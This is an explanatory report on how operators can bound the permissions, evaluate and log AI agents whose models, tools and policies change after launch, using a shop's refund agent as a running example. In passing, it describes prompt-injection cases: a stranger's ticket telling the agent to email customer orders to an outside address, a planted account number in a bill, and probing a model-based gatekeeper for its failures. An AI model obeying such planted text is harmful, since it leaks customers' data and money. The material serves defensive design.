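# Bounded permissions, continuous evaluation and inspectable records for AI systems that change after launch

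## What the requirements are, and why a changing system needs them

Bounded permissions, continuous evaluation and inspectable records are three requirements for operating an artificial intelligence (AI) system that keeps changing after launch. Bounded permissions limit the data the system can read and the actions it can take. Continuous evaluation means the operator tests the system before each change and measures its behaviour in use afterwards. Inspectable records let someone establish, perhaps months later, what the system did and which version was running. Alongside these requirements, a named person decides whether a change goes ahead and answers for the result.

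Most of these systems run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on huge quantities of it. Older software changes after launch too, but an engineer can read the altered lines of code and work out much of what they will do. Nobody can do that with a retrained language model, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers. People find out what an update did largely by trying it.

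Suppose a shop runs a customer-support agent. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as reading files, sending messages or running commands. This one reads support tickets and orders, and issues refunds of up to 50 dollars. The shop tests it on old tickets, and a manager approves it for use. Six months after launch, the shop installs a second version with a new model and an added tool for sending email. The refund limit is still 50 dollars, but it is much less clear that the manager's approval covers the new version.

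### The parts of a system, and how they change

An AI system is the model together with its instructions, tools, data sources, permissions and safeguards, as an organisation runs it. Each exact combination of those parts is a system version, so changing any part makes a new version. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly states that the baseline a team fixes for a release can include prompts, the packaged software environment, tools, permissions and approval policies.

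*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly documented incidents and concludes that the same model can fail differently on the same task under different configurations. What a user can see, stop or undo depends on how much the agent does before a person is next involved, which the operator sets at deployment. Public incident collections can't establish failure rates, but they do show that the model alone is too small a unit to approve, which is why the system boundary is drawn so wide.

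The table lists what can change after launch, with an invented example for each.

| Part | What changes | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that training produces) | The supplier retrains the model, or the operator switches to another | The new model takes vague complaints for refund requests |
| Instructions | Staff edit the standing text that tells the model its job | A request for a warmer tone makes refunds more frequent |
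| Tools | The operator connects a new tool, or a tool's maker alters an existing one | The shop adds email |
| Retrieved data | Documents that the system looks up change, or its stored memories accumulate | The shop rewrites its returns policy |
| Permissions | The operator widens access, or leaves old access in place | Order records start to include payment details |
| Routing | Software sends some requests to a different model | A cheaper model handles the night's tickets |
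| Safeguards | Someone tightens or loosens a filter on inputs or outputs | A stricter filter discards angry complaints |
| Unannounced supplier updates | Any part that the supplier hosts changes under the same name | The shop notices only that refunds have risen |

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) group such changes into a model layer, a system layer (instructions, filters, retrieval, tools and routing) and a surface layer, which covers differences between a supplier's chatbot and the service it sells to programmers. They observe that governance rules apply mainly to the model, while many of the changes happen in the system layer.

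### Why an approval at launch goes stale

A test gives information about the version tested. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) formalize this in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. A name *i*, such as a model's public label, refers to some configuration *r(i)*. The name is stable over a context *C* (a period, a region, a group of users) if it refers to the same configuration every time anyone uses it within *C*. A safety claim about *i* is "bound" when the name is stable and the configuration is recoverable. Otherwise it is "unbound". An unbound claim may have been true of the system tested, but a later reader cannot tell which system that was. "The refund agent passed its tests" becomes unbound once the shop gives version 2 the old name and keeps no record of the difference.

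The same thing happens to approvals. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server publishes each tool's name, description and schema (a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts). The user approves the tool and the agent then calls it. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared successive releases of 39 public MCP servers and found 580 backward-compatible schema changes, meaning that every old call still worked. Of those, 412 also widened what the tool would accept. In one case, a tool for running commands gained an input that selects the command interpreter, so a safety rule written for one interpreter no longer determined what could run.

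Many of the 412 are minor. By hand-labelling, the three researchers found at least 76 that added or widened an input with real authority, such as a destination for data, and these were concentrated in a few servers. The sample proves that silent widening occurs, but because it was not random, it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Ameur and colleagues also examined eight client programs and scanners, and none of the six whose behaviour they could determine prompted the user to approve a widened tool again.

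Not every change needs a full new approval. On the same servers, a rule requiring fresh approval whenever any part of a tool's definition changed would have generated 2,004 requests, 807 of them for altered descriptions or titles alone. People who face that many requests are likely to stop reading them. So somebody has to judge which changes matter, which makes the principle hard to apply. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots, proposes an impact analysis for each safety-relevant change, targeted tests for minor ones, and possibly a renewed evaluation when the robot gains physical authority or meets new hazards. Legal frameworks refer to "material" or "substantial" change but, as Abraham and Bucknall complain, seldom tie these terms to a threshold in behaviour.

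All this assumes that the operator knows about the change. Often it does not, because it rents the model and calls it through an application programming interface (API). *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes suppliers updating weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure behind an unchanged address. It cites an early measurement in which the share of code from OpenAI's GPT-4 that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. A change in formatting can stop code from running, so the figure does not prove that the model had become worse at programming, but software that executed the code directly would still have failed more often.

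An API name can stay the same even when the supplier announces updates to the model behind it. The name "deepseek-chat", from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, covered ten documented releases in nineteen months, by Abraham and Bucknall's count. Suppliers offer dated or "pinned" names to address this, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that third parties largely do not monitor these services.

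Over two months in 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed request 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names and recorded the "fingerprint" OpenAI uses to label the configuration behind each answer. All six names were for older models, and four included a date. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and the one with the fewest was a dated name. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the fingerprint covers, and new hardware might change it without changing any answers. The experiment therefore shows that the serving set-up changed often, but not whether the models' behaviour changed too.

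Behaviour can also shift when neither the operator nor the model's supplier has changed anything. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent "skills" (reusable packages of instructions and code), explains how an unmodified skill can fail when the surrounding tools or data formats change. Stored memories can also change behaviour. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on the same scenarios with no memory, neutral memories and biased memories, in five trials each. It measured drift as the rate of degraded tool calls with biased memories minus the rate with neutral ones. Every model tested showed drift, which persisted when the models acquired the memories through simulated conversations. The biased memories were constructed for the experiment, so the result shows that such memories can cause drift, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

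Such shifts may not trigger an alarm. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After a quiet model update, it sometimes fails to do so. Monitoring that tracks only errors and delays would show a healthy system for weeks.

### Four questions

Whoever is responsible for a changing system needs to keep track of what it can reach, how it behaves, what it has done, and who made the decisions.

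An agent's permissions determine its reach. A permission is a rule that allows one kind of operation on one kind of resource, such as reading orders. A grant is the set of permissions an agent holds for a task, with its conditions and expiry. Version 1 of the refund agent has a grant to read tickets, read orders and issue refunds, on the condition that no refund exceeds 50 dollars. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes the grant from the list of connected tools, which determines only what the agent can invoke.

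*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out two principles of computer security that govern how to write and enforce a grant. Least privilege means that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and shortens the list of programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege. Complete mediation means that the system should check authority for every protected operation, every time. The paper advises scepticism about designs that save effort by remembering the result of an earlier check, and calls for updating remembered results whenever authority changes. The same warning applies to a launch approval that nobody revisits, because the approval is also a remembered result.

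Both principles are harder to apply to agents. An agent picks its own route to a goal, as Zhou and Zhang point out, and different routes need different permissions. A single action may also affect several services. For agents, mediation is a policy check, a test run outside the model before each action to determine whether the grant allows it. The check is outside the model because the model may fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. For sensitive steps, the operator can also require an approval, which is a person's explicit consent to one action or one change to the system.

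Adding the email tool alone can change the answer considerably. A permission to send email, with no limits attached, lets the refund agent write to anyone about anything. Zhou and Zhang describe a nearly identical case, in which a user allows one summary to go to one recipient, but the system translates this into a general permission to send mail, so the mail service has no basis for refusing other recipients. The shop has a further problem because strangers write the tickets. In version 1, a ticket telling the agent to forward recent orders to an outside address was harmless because the agent could not send anything. In version 2, the same ticket may extract customer data, so the permission to read orders has become more dangerous even though nobody changed it.

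Knowing how the system behaves now requires continuous evaluation, which means testing before each change and measuring the system in use afterwards, with results that can stop or reverse the change. Much of this work is looking for regressions, which are cases that the old version handled correctly and the new version does not. Averages can hide regressions, since a new model may settle more tickets overall but refuse refunds for broken goods that the old model granted. In a staged release, the operator gives the new version to a small share of users first and expands access only if the measurements hold. Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, works only while the supplier still serves the old model.

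An investigator needs a trace to find out what the system did. A trace is the ordered record of an agent's inputs, tool calls, results and approvals during one task. A change record shows what changed between two versions, why, on what test results and who made the decision. That decision belongs to the accountable owner, the named person who decides whether a system may run or change and who answers for the result. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption*, for instance, calls for this person's documented authorisation and reasons before deployment. An audit is a check, by someone independent of the team concerned, of whether these practices exist and work.

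Each answer is of little use without the others. A test result means little if nobody knows which version the testers examined, and outsiders usually don't know. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but OpenAI sells dated snapshots through its API, and the report does not link the scores to the snapshots. Abraham and Bucknall looked for such a link at nine model suppliers and found that no supplier let an outsider confirm that the model being served is the one evaluated. One person did the scoring and used only public material, so the suppliers may have better records internally.

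Permissions and tests each address problems the other misses. A 50-dollar refund limit does not stop an agent from paying 49 dollars to everyone who asks, and only measurement reveals that pattern. Tests sample a few of an unlimited number of situations, while the limit caps each refund even in situations nobody thought to test. When refunds jump on a Tuesday, traces show which tickets the agent paid, but only the change record shows that a supplier's update or a colleague's edit came on Monday. An alarm achieves little unless somebody has the authority and the duty to switch the agent off.

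### What kinds of evidence exist

An approval can go out of date when the system changes; this follows almost by logic alone. Only evidence can show whether these practices keep a changing system safe at a cost organisations will bear, and that evidence varies widely in quality.

Designs and formal proofs show what a mechanism would guarantee if its assumptions hold. Ameur and colleagues, for example, have a machine-checked proof that a series of tool updates cannot add up to wider authority if each update passes their test. They also state that a tool can change its behaviour without changing its schema, which no schema check will catch. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, but usually in an artificial setting. Usage data show what people do with real agents, but the companies that hold the data also sell the agents and choose what to publish. Surveys reach more organisations, but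 they record what respondents believe or wish to report about their own controls, sometimes on behalf of a vendor that sells such controls.

Case reports show that a failure can happen, and often how, but they don't include a count of the systems that ran without incident. Wang and colleagues found that incident reports rarely document approval requirements or the scope of an agent's actions consistently, and these are the details most needed here. Regulated industries such as medicine have experience approving changes to products already in use, but their technology differs from language models in ways that limit the comparison. Audits can establish whether a particular organisation does what it claims, as far as its records allow an auditor to check.

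## Designs for limiting what a system can access and do

An operator limits an agent by deciding which operations it may perform on which resources, and enforcing that decision somewhere the model cannot change it. Most of the mechanisms come from ordinary computer security, where programmers know in advance roughly what their program will do. Most of the difficulty in these designs arises because nobody has that knowledge about an agent.

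### From inventory to revocation

The operator first lists every agent it runs and the credentials each one holds. A credential is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of who is calling. Microsoft's security guidance for customers places this step in the first 30 to 90 days, along with removing overly broad roles. The shop might discover that its refund agent holds a key to the entire order database because a developer copied it in during the pilot to save time.

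Each agent then gets its own identity, with a stated purpose and a named owner. If several agents share one key, the shop cannot tell from the database logs which of them read an order, or cut one off without cutting off the others. Microsoft adds that teams often don't decide whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or some mixture. After an incident, the logs may show which tool ran but not who authorised it.

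An agent's role can set a ceiling on the permissions it receives for any individual task. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) derives this ceiling once from company policy and makes it a fixed lookup that no later step can exceed. In Noyan's model company, an engineering agent may receive a credential to read a database, but a legal agent may not, because no legal work there involves the database. An agent that belongs to no department gets its own ceiling. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a similar limit, called a "permission boundary". According to AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, the boundary holds even if someone modifies the agent's own permissions.

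A ceiling on an engineering agent's permissions is too loose for daily work, because it is the same whether the agent is summarising a help file or repairing a live system. The operator therefore grants narrower permissions for each task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but have no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. These permissions can't be listed in advance, as a phone app's can, because they depend on what the user has just typed.

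Services receive the grant as credentials, which should expire soon. AWS recommends 15 to 60 minutes. When an occasional step needs more authority, both companies advise raising the agent's permissions for that step alone and lowering them automatically afterwards. Noyan prefers withholding credentials to monitoring their use, because an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however clever its reasoning.

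A gateway, which is a program between the agent and its tools, checks requests against the policy. Reading needs a check as much as writing does, so *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) counts both as tool invocations that require authorization. A second language model would be a weak gatekeeper. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if it refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the 1% it allows. Microsoft also wants each service behind the gateway to repeat the check, in case a call arrives by another route.

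Some legitimate actions will fall outside the grant or carry unusual risk, and these go to a person for approval. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, has the gateway score each action:

*impact* = *w*₁ × *irreversibility* + *w*₂ × *reach of the damage* + *w*₃ × *sensitivity of the data*

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. An action above a set threshold needs an approval token, which works only once, for that exact action with those parameters in that session. If the manager approves a 72-dollar refund on one order, the agent cannot use the approval on another order. Someone still has to choose the weights and the threshold. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) assigns this job to accountable people rather than the agent, and says they should decide in advance which actions need review, record the decision, and revisit it as conditions change.

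The last step is ending the grant, either by letting it expire or by withdrawing it. Microsoft warns that temporary access with no expiry date becomes permanent in practice, and it advises operators to test disabling an agent as they would any other feature. It also calls for renewed approval whenever a workflow changes materially, while AWS calls for a quarterly review to remove unused permissions. Both companies sell the products that carry out these steps, and their guidance comes without evidence that customers who follow it have fewer incidents.

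For the refund agent, the procedure might produce the grant below. Writing it out reveals two permissions that a quick description leaves out, one for the returns policy and one for notes.

| Operation | Resource | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The ticket in hand | While the ticket is open |
| Read | Orders | Any order from the past year, because customers misquote order numbers |
| Read | The returns policy | None |
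| Write | Notes on the ticket | Visible to staff only |
| Refund | The order the ticket concerns | At most 50 dollars per order |

The grant lasts 30 minutes or until the ticket closes, and a larger refund needs the manager's approval.

### Four families of mechanism

Zhou and Zhang sort research on agent access control into four families, which cover different stages between a person's intention and an effect in the world.

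| Family | What it checks | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Policy specification and derivation | What the task and the organisation's rules allow | The written rules match what people meant, and the facts they test are accurate |
| Identity and delegation | Who is acting, for whom, and with how much authority | The identities are genuine, and every service interprets the grant in the same way |
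| Action and resource enforcement | Each call and its arguments, at the point where it would take effect | Every route to the resource passes through the check, and the description of each tool's effects is correct |
| Information-flow control | Where data may go, and what it may influence, once the agent has read it | The labels on the data are accurate and survive copying and summarising |

The shop needs policy specification to set the 50-dollar refund limit and enforcement to check each refund against it. It also needs identity controls to confirm that the caller is the refund agent and not another program with a copied key, and information-flow control to keep one customer's address out of another customer's email.

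Each family can work correctly by its own lights while a restriction disappears between them. Zhou and Zhang state what has to hold. Let *P* be the approved policy and *M(P)* the credentials and rules that implement it. If *E(M(P))* stands for the effects those controls allow, and *α* restates the effects in the policy's vocabulary, then

*α(E(M(P)))* ⊆ the effects that *P* permits.

An implementation that is stricter than the policy costs useful work. One that is looser lets the agent do things nobody approved.

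Permissions are often broader than a task requires because of how services grant access. Many use OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise one program to act on an account elsewhere without revealing the password. OAuth grants access in units called "scopes". *Beyond OAuth* (2026) criticises scopes for covering a kind of operation, such as starting a transfer, when a task implies one particular transfer with an amount and a recipient. The receiving server cannot distinguish the intended transfer from any other that the scope permits. The paper proposes deriving the authorisation from the task instead.

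Sometimes no single scope is the smallest. Google publishes the scopes that authorise each method of 517 programming interfaces. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) explains that any one of the listed scopes is enough, and the developer chooses which to use. Suppose a method accepts either a scope for reading every file or a scope for reading and changing a single folder. Neither contains the other, so "least privilege" has no unique answer. MiniScope, a system that computes the permissions a plan needs, resolves such ties by minimising a penalty, so the result depends on how somebody set the penalties.

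### Attaching permissions to resources

An agent that needs to add one calendar entry usually gets access to the calendar's whole programming interface, which also lets it read or delete everything else. An operator can narrow this access by restricting a tool's arguments, for instance by listing the recipients an email tool will accept. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, object that such a rule covers only one tool, so someone has to write it again if the agent can reach the same data through another tool or by clicking on a web page. Their access-control framework, AC4A, attaches permissions to the resource itself, so they apply however the agent reaches it.

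Each application describes its resources as a tree, such as a calendar divided into years, then months, then days. A permission pairs a place in the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026. When the agent makes a call, AC4A intercepts it, and a "permission function" written by the application's developer translates the call and its arguments into the permissions the call requires. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the agent holds from those required and allows the call only if none remain.

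Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a flight booking that involved a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read the calendar for June 2026 could not read July or add an event on 29 June. When an agent worked in a browser, AC4A covered the parts of the page the agent had no permission to see. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests by hand, so the demonstration shows that the check works in these cases, but not how often a real agent would run into it.

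The design suits a system that changes, because when the shop replaces its order-lookup tool, the permission to read orders stays the same and only the translation for the new tool needs writing. But a permission on a branch of the tree also covers anything added to that branch later. Sharma and Grossman count it as an advantage that existing permissions keep working when, for example, a calendar gains an entry for working hours under each day. If the shop adds payment details under each order, however, the refund agent can read them immediately, even though nobody decided that it should.

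AC4A also relies entirely on the permission function being correct. If the function lists only January for a call that reads through mid-February, the agent gets the extra two weeks. The framework cannot yet express conditions on amounts, so the refund agent's 50-dollar limit would need a workaround that defines "refunds up to 50 dollars" as a separate resource. Permissions last until somebody removes them. In one setting, a language model works out what permission a refused call needed and grants it automatically, which AC4A's designers describe as insecure.

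### When permitted calls combine into harm

An agent can pass all these checks and still do something nobody would have allowed. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent preparing a summary for executives. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. The agent has permission to make each of the four calls, but together they send out confidential salary data. The paper calls this "permission laundering", and it can happen without an attacker.

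Now add the email tool to the refund agent, as a sixth permission with no condition on the recipient. A set of *n* permissions contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five permissions make 10 pairs and six make 15. The five new pairs each join email to something the agent could already do:

- With the returns policy, email is harmless, because the policy is public.
- With notes, the agent can pass staff remarks about a customer to that customer.
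- With refunds, it can announce a refund, which is presumably why the shop wanted email, but also one it never issued.
- With tickets, a stranger's text can shape a message that goes out under the shop's name.
- With orders, email opens the disclosure route already described, in which a stranger's ticket extracts customer data.

A reviewer who looks only at the new line in the grant, which lets a support agent send email, will probably approve it and miss the last of these pairs. Reviewers therefore have to review the whole grant again whenever the tools change.

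Muruaga keeps the review of tool pairs manageable by grouping tools by type of action. In one test setting, 32 office tools made 496 pairs, but grouping them into eight types left 28, of which Muruaga prohibited seven. The gateway records which types the agent has used in the session and blocks any action that would complete a prohibited pair. Some leaks take three steps without containing a prohibited pair, such as reading a document, writing a copy elsewhere and then sending it to a colleague, so the design also allows rules on longer sequences. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) instead merges the policies of the individual tools into one at the start of each session.

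Muruaga proves that, under the pair rule, no sequence of admitted actions can produce a harmful outcome if that outcome requires a pair of actions on the prohibited list. The gateway records whichever action comes first and refuses the other. The proof assumes that the list is complete and stays fixed during the session, and that the gateway judges actions one at a time. Completeness matters most. In one of Muruaga's tests, deleting a single pair from the list let about 40% of attempted data thefts succeed.

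An attacker who manipulates the model still cannot get past a correctly enforced limit, but the proof does not show whether the organisation chose the right limit. The theorem would still hold if the shop had typed 5,000 dollars instead of 50, or had forgotten that order records contain addresses.

For the refund agent, a flat ban on reading orders and then sending email is too blunt, since the shop wants to write to customers about their orders. Muruaga lets the declared purpose of a session lift particular pairs, but lifting this one reopens the route. ChainCaps is more discriminating. It gives each piece of data a "budget", meaning the set of destinations the data may still reach, and when a tool combines several inputs, the output keeps only the destinations they all share:

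*B*(output) = *Pass*(tool) ∩ *B*(input 1) ∩ *B*(input 2) ∩ …

Here *Pass*(tool) is the most that the tool's description allows. Suppose Ana's order may go to staff or to Ana, and Ben's to staff or to Ben. A message based only on Ana's order can go to Ana, but one that draws on both orders can go only to staff. Because intersection never adds a destination, no chain of tools can send data to a destination its sources did not allow, unless someone issues a signed, one-time exception.

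ChainCaps cannot track which parts of the model's context influenced an answer, so it treats all of them as if they did. Once the agent has looked at Ben's order, it cannot write to Ana in the same session, even about something unrelated to Ben. Resetting the record at the start of each ticket helps, as long as the agent carries nothing over in stored memories. The guarantee also depends on correct tool descriptions and on data moving only where ChainCaps can monitor it.

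A simpler rule might be enough for the shop. *ToolFence* (2026) discusses an agent that has to pay the recipient named in a bill, while a planted message supplies a different account number. The agent calls the expected payment tool, so checking the tool's name doesn't reveal the problem. The check has to establish that the recipient came from the bill. Similarly, the shop could write its sixth permission as "send email to the address on the order the ticket concerns", and the gateway would take the address from the order record, never from the ticket. If a stranger quoted Ana's order number, the email would then go to Ana.

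Agents can also combine their permissions. If the shop runs a newsletter agent that can read ticket notes and send email, the refund agent could copy order details into a note and the newsletter agent could email them out, though neither holds both permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes mapping such links before deployment. The map has an arrow from agent U to agent V if two conditions hold. U must be able to write something that V can read, or the two must be able to exchange messages. Their combined permissions must also span more of the organisation than a threshold the security team has chosen. Parisel also counts the authority to approve another agent's access, which an ordinary permission review may overlook when the approving agent can read nothing sensitive itself. An arrow marks a configuration worth examining and does not show that any data has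 flowed.

### Granting permissions before the plan exists

The basic objection to least privilege for agents is that permissions have to be set before a task starts, but the access it requires becomes clear only during the task. For example, a refund agent might be given access to a year of orders because nobody can tell beforehand which order a ticket will concern.

One response is to derive the policy from the task. In Conseca, a system that Sharma and Grossman compare with their own, a language model that sees only trusted information, such as the user's request, writes a policy for that request. An ordinary program then enforces the policy, and web pages or documents that the agent reads later cannot change it. This approach becomes harder when the task changes. In the GitLab example, the user might next ask for a summary of issue 745. That requires different permissions, but by then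 the agent's context includes text from the web page, some of which may be hostile. Clearing the context is safe but discards the agent's work. The alternative is to adjust the policy securely while untrusted text is present, which Christodorescu and colleagues treat as an open research problem.

The refund agent takes requests from strangers. If the shop based the agent's permissions on the wording of a ticket, customers would in effect decide what the agent may do. The shop can safely base permissions only on information it controls, such as the ticket's category or the logged-in user's account.

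Zhou and Zhang suggest granting access in stages, starting with limited exploration. The refund agent could first run a search that returns only order numbers and dates, then receive permission to read one full record once it finds a match. This would remove the broadest permission from its grant but add a step.

Zhou and Zhang also argue that least privilege should apply to the choice of plan. For example, an assistant writing a report could process the approved records on the company's own machine, or retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The outsourced plan may need every one of its permissions, so a tool that minimises permissions for that plan will find nothing to remove, even though the local plan would do the job with less disclosure. They propose that the agent look for a plan *π* that is good enough for the goal and whose required permissions *A(π)*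 fall within the current grant *G* (*A(π)* ⊆ *G*). The agent should ask for more permissions only if it finds no such plan. A person has to weigh the plans when they have no clear ranking, for instance when one needs sensitive local files and another needs an outside service.

### Delegated work that outlives its approval

When an agent passes part of a task to another agent, it also passes on authority. Muruaga's gateway narrows that authority at each handover. The delegate receives only the resources and actions allowed by both the delegating agent's scope and the delegate's own role, and it inherits every prohibited combination. An attacker who takes over a delegate is bound by the same limits.

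Limits on quantities need separate treatment because delegates can each stay within their own limit and together exceed the total. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent authorised to buy one item, which delegates to two others with a limit of one item each. Each buys one, so the user ends up with two. In the same way, two delegates of the refund agent could each pay 50 dollars on one order. To prevent this, a delegate must reserve an amount in a shared record before spending it, with the limit checked and the reservation made in a single indivisible step. If a payment request then times out, the reservation has to stay until the payment service confirms what happened, because the money may already have been sent.

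Revoking an agent's access may not stop work it has already delegated. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) construct a case in which an operator cancels a task and receives confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees its process exit. But a queue at another company has already accepted a message from the agent, and a remote worker later acts on it. The operator's observations were accurate, but the confirmation meant only that the other side had accepted a request to cancel, and revoking the token had no effect on work already in the queue.

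One design blocks actions at the services that carry them out. The operator revokes an authority at a recorded time, and each service installs a "fence" to refuse any later action that depends on that authority. The services return signed statements, and the operator's software accounts for every message that was in transit between them. The result is that the authority has stopped, that it has not, or that its status is undetermined. A timeout never counts as success, and the result is undetermined if a service offers no way to query or block pending work.

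Somebody also has to establish which agents should lose their authority. Suppose the shop's support agent and its warehouse agent both delegate to an address-lookup agent. If support withdraws its delegation, the lookup agent should carry on working for the warehouse. A system that revokes everything downstream of the withdrawn delegation would shut it off. A system that stops at the company's boundary makes the opposite mistake and misses helpers that another company runs. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the correct set for a network of delegations *G* and a withdrawn delegation *e*:

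*T* = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

These are the agents that had a chain of authority before the withdrawal and have none after it. If support and the warehouse withdraw their delegations together, the lookup agent must stop. But software that handles the two withdrawals separately revokes nothing, because each time it finds the other delegation still in place. The formula assumes that either delegation is enough, so a rule that requires both would need a different formula. Zhu and Wang add that if only support withdraws, the agent must switch explicitly to the warehouse's authority, or it could keep using permissions that came from support.

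Limits tied to a session are a less demanding defence. If everything the agent holds expires when the ticket closes, there is less to track down afterwards. But Muruaga acknowledges that an agent could read a confidential document in one session and send it in the next, because the gateway's record of prohibited pairs also resets. Some systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey close that gap by keeping a history of disclosures across tasks, though this means maintaining the record indefinitely, and none of these methods can recall an email that has already arrived.

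### Writing and maintaining the policy

Every design so far requires people to write some document, such as a role table, a list of prohibited pairs or a description of each tool. Sharma and Grossman consider the upkeep of AC4A's translations its most significant practical limitation, and Jiang and colleagues found that the quality of tool descriptions was the main bottleneck for ChainCaps. Muruaga's lists of prohibited pairs were short, with three to nine pairs in each of six test settings, but a company is much less tidy than a benchmark and may need longer lists.

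Trying a policy on sample tasks can expose its gaps and contradictions. Noyan generated 600 synthetic office tasks, labelled the permissions each one required, and compared them with the role ceilings. At first, 46 tasks exceeded their role's ceiling. After several rounds of revising the tasks and the policy together, three did. Because the tasks and the company were both invented, the exercise cannot show that the policy would suit a real workplace. A follow-up, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), tests the full design.

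People can also loosen a sound policy under ordinary pressure. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a read-only role, then wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants it broader access instead of redesigning the role. The same could easily happen at the shop, where the rule that email goes only to the address on the order will block messages to a customer who has since changed address. After a few complaints, someone may lift the rule for everyone. AWS lists as a common mistake widening an agent's permissions in response to an access error without first investigating whether the agent should have had that access.

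## Designs for recording what a system did and which version did it

Suppose someone at the shop does lift the email rule, and six months later a customer complains about a message the refund agent sent. The person who investigates was probably not there at the time. The system is inspectable if that person can take one consequential action and establish:

- which system version took it
- what inputs the agent had
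- which grant was in force
- what tool call the agent made, and what effect the call had
- whether anyone approved the action
- which change record lies behind that version

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented case in which a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage and a complaint arrives months later. The bank then has to find out which model the assistant was using when it made the recommendation, which instructions and settings were active, and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many organisations this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, but they don't give a figure.

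Running the agent again is no substitute for a record. Kainan and Hershman point out in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) that the same request can take a different path the next time. Both work for JFrog, a software company with an interest in selling such records.

### The fields, one by one

A log entry starts by identifying the agent: the account it used, the person or department it acted for, and its accountable owner. If another agent delegated the work, the entry also needs the delegating agent's identity, the scope of the delegated authority, and a pointer to the matching entry in the delegating agent's log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) includes these details so that a reviewer can follow a request from one company to another.

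A version label such as "version 2" is reliable only if someone remembers to change it whenever the system changes. A hash is safer because it is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. The shop could list the hashes of its instructions, tool definitions, policy and filters in one file, a manifest, and use the manifest's hash as the version identifier. It cannot hash a model that it rents. Kainan and Hershman's format has one field for the model requested and another for the model that responded, so a reviewer can see which dated release was used when the request gave only a general name. Both fields are optional, as are the lists of tools and human reviewers, so an entry could follow the format and still fail the reconstruction test.

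Agent Flight Recorder's trace separates the call the model proposed, the call the software sent, and what changed as a result. These can differ because a gateway may block the proposed call, or the payment service may return an error while the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) builds a similar separation into the program that runs the agent. The trace should also include the inputs, each with its source and hash.

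The record of a policy check needs the verdict, the rule behind it and the policy version, because the refund limit may have been different when the check ran. The record of an approval needs the approver's name, the time, what the approver saw on the screen and a count of how often the agent has used the approval. When an agent retries a step or resumes after a crash, it may receive a new single-use token for an action it has already carried out, so one approval can produce two refunds. Shah and Kathrotia (*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026) therefore keep the count in storage that the agent cannot change.

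Ojewale and colleagues give each decision behind a change its own log entry. An entry may record the approval of a release, a temporary waiver of a normal control, or an attestation to a fact, such as the completion of a test. It includes the name of the person who decided, the reasons, the versions covered, any conditions and links to the evidence. Software can then block a release that has no approval entry. The three researchers built a small program library to show that existing tools can produce such entries, but they did not test whether the entries help investigators reach better answers.

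For one refund by the example agent, the full entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | refund-agent, acting for the support department; accountable owner M. Ortiz |
| System version | Version 2, manifest hash 9c41…; model requested under the supplier's general name; the supplier reports its release of 3 March |
| Inputs | Ticket 8841 (from a customer, untrusted); order 5127 (shop database); returns policy, revision 12 |
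| Grant in force | 13:58 to 14:28; refunds up to 50 dollars per order, more with a manager's approval |
| Proposed call | Refund 72 dollars on order 5127 |
| Policy check | Amount exceeds 50 dollars, so a manager must approve; policy revision 7 |
| Approval | R. Patel, 14:09, for 72 dollars on order 5127, after viewing the ticket and the order; one use, now spent |
| Call sent, and effect | 14:10, refund of 72 dollars; the payment service confirmed it under reference 60317 |
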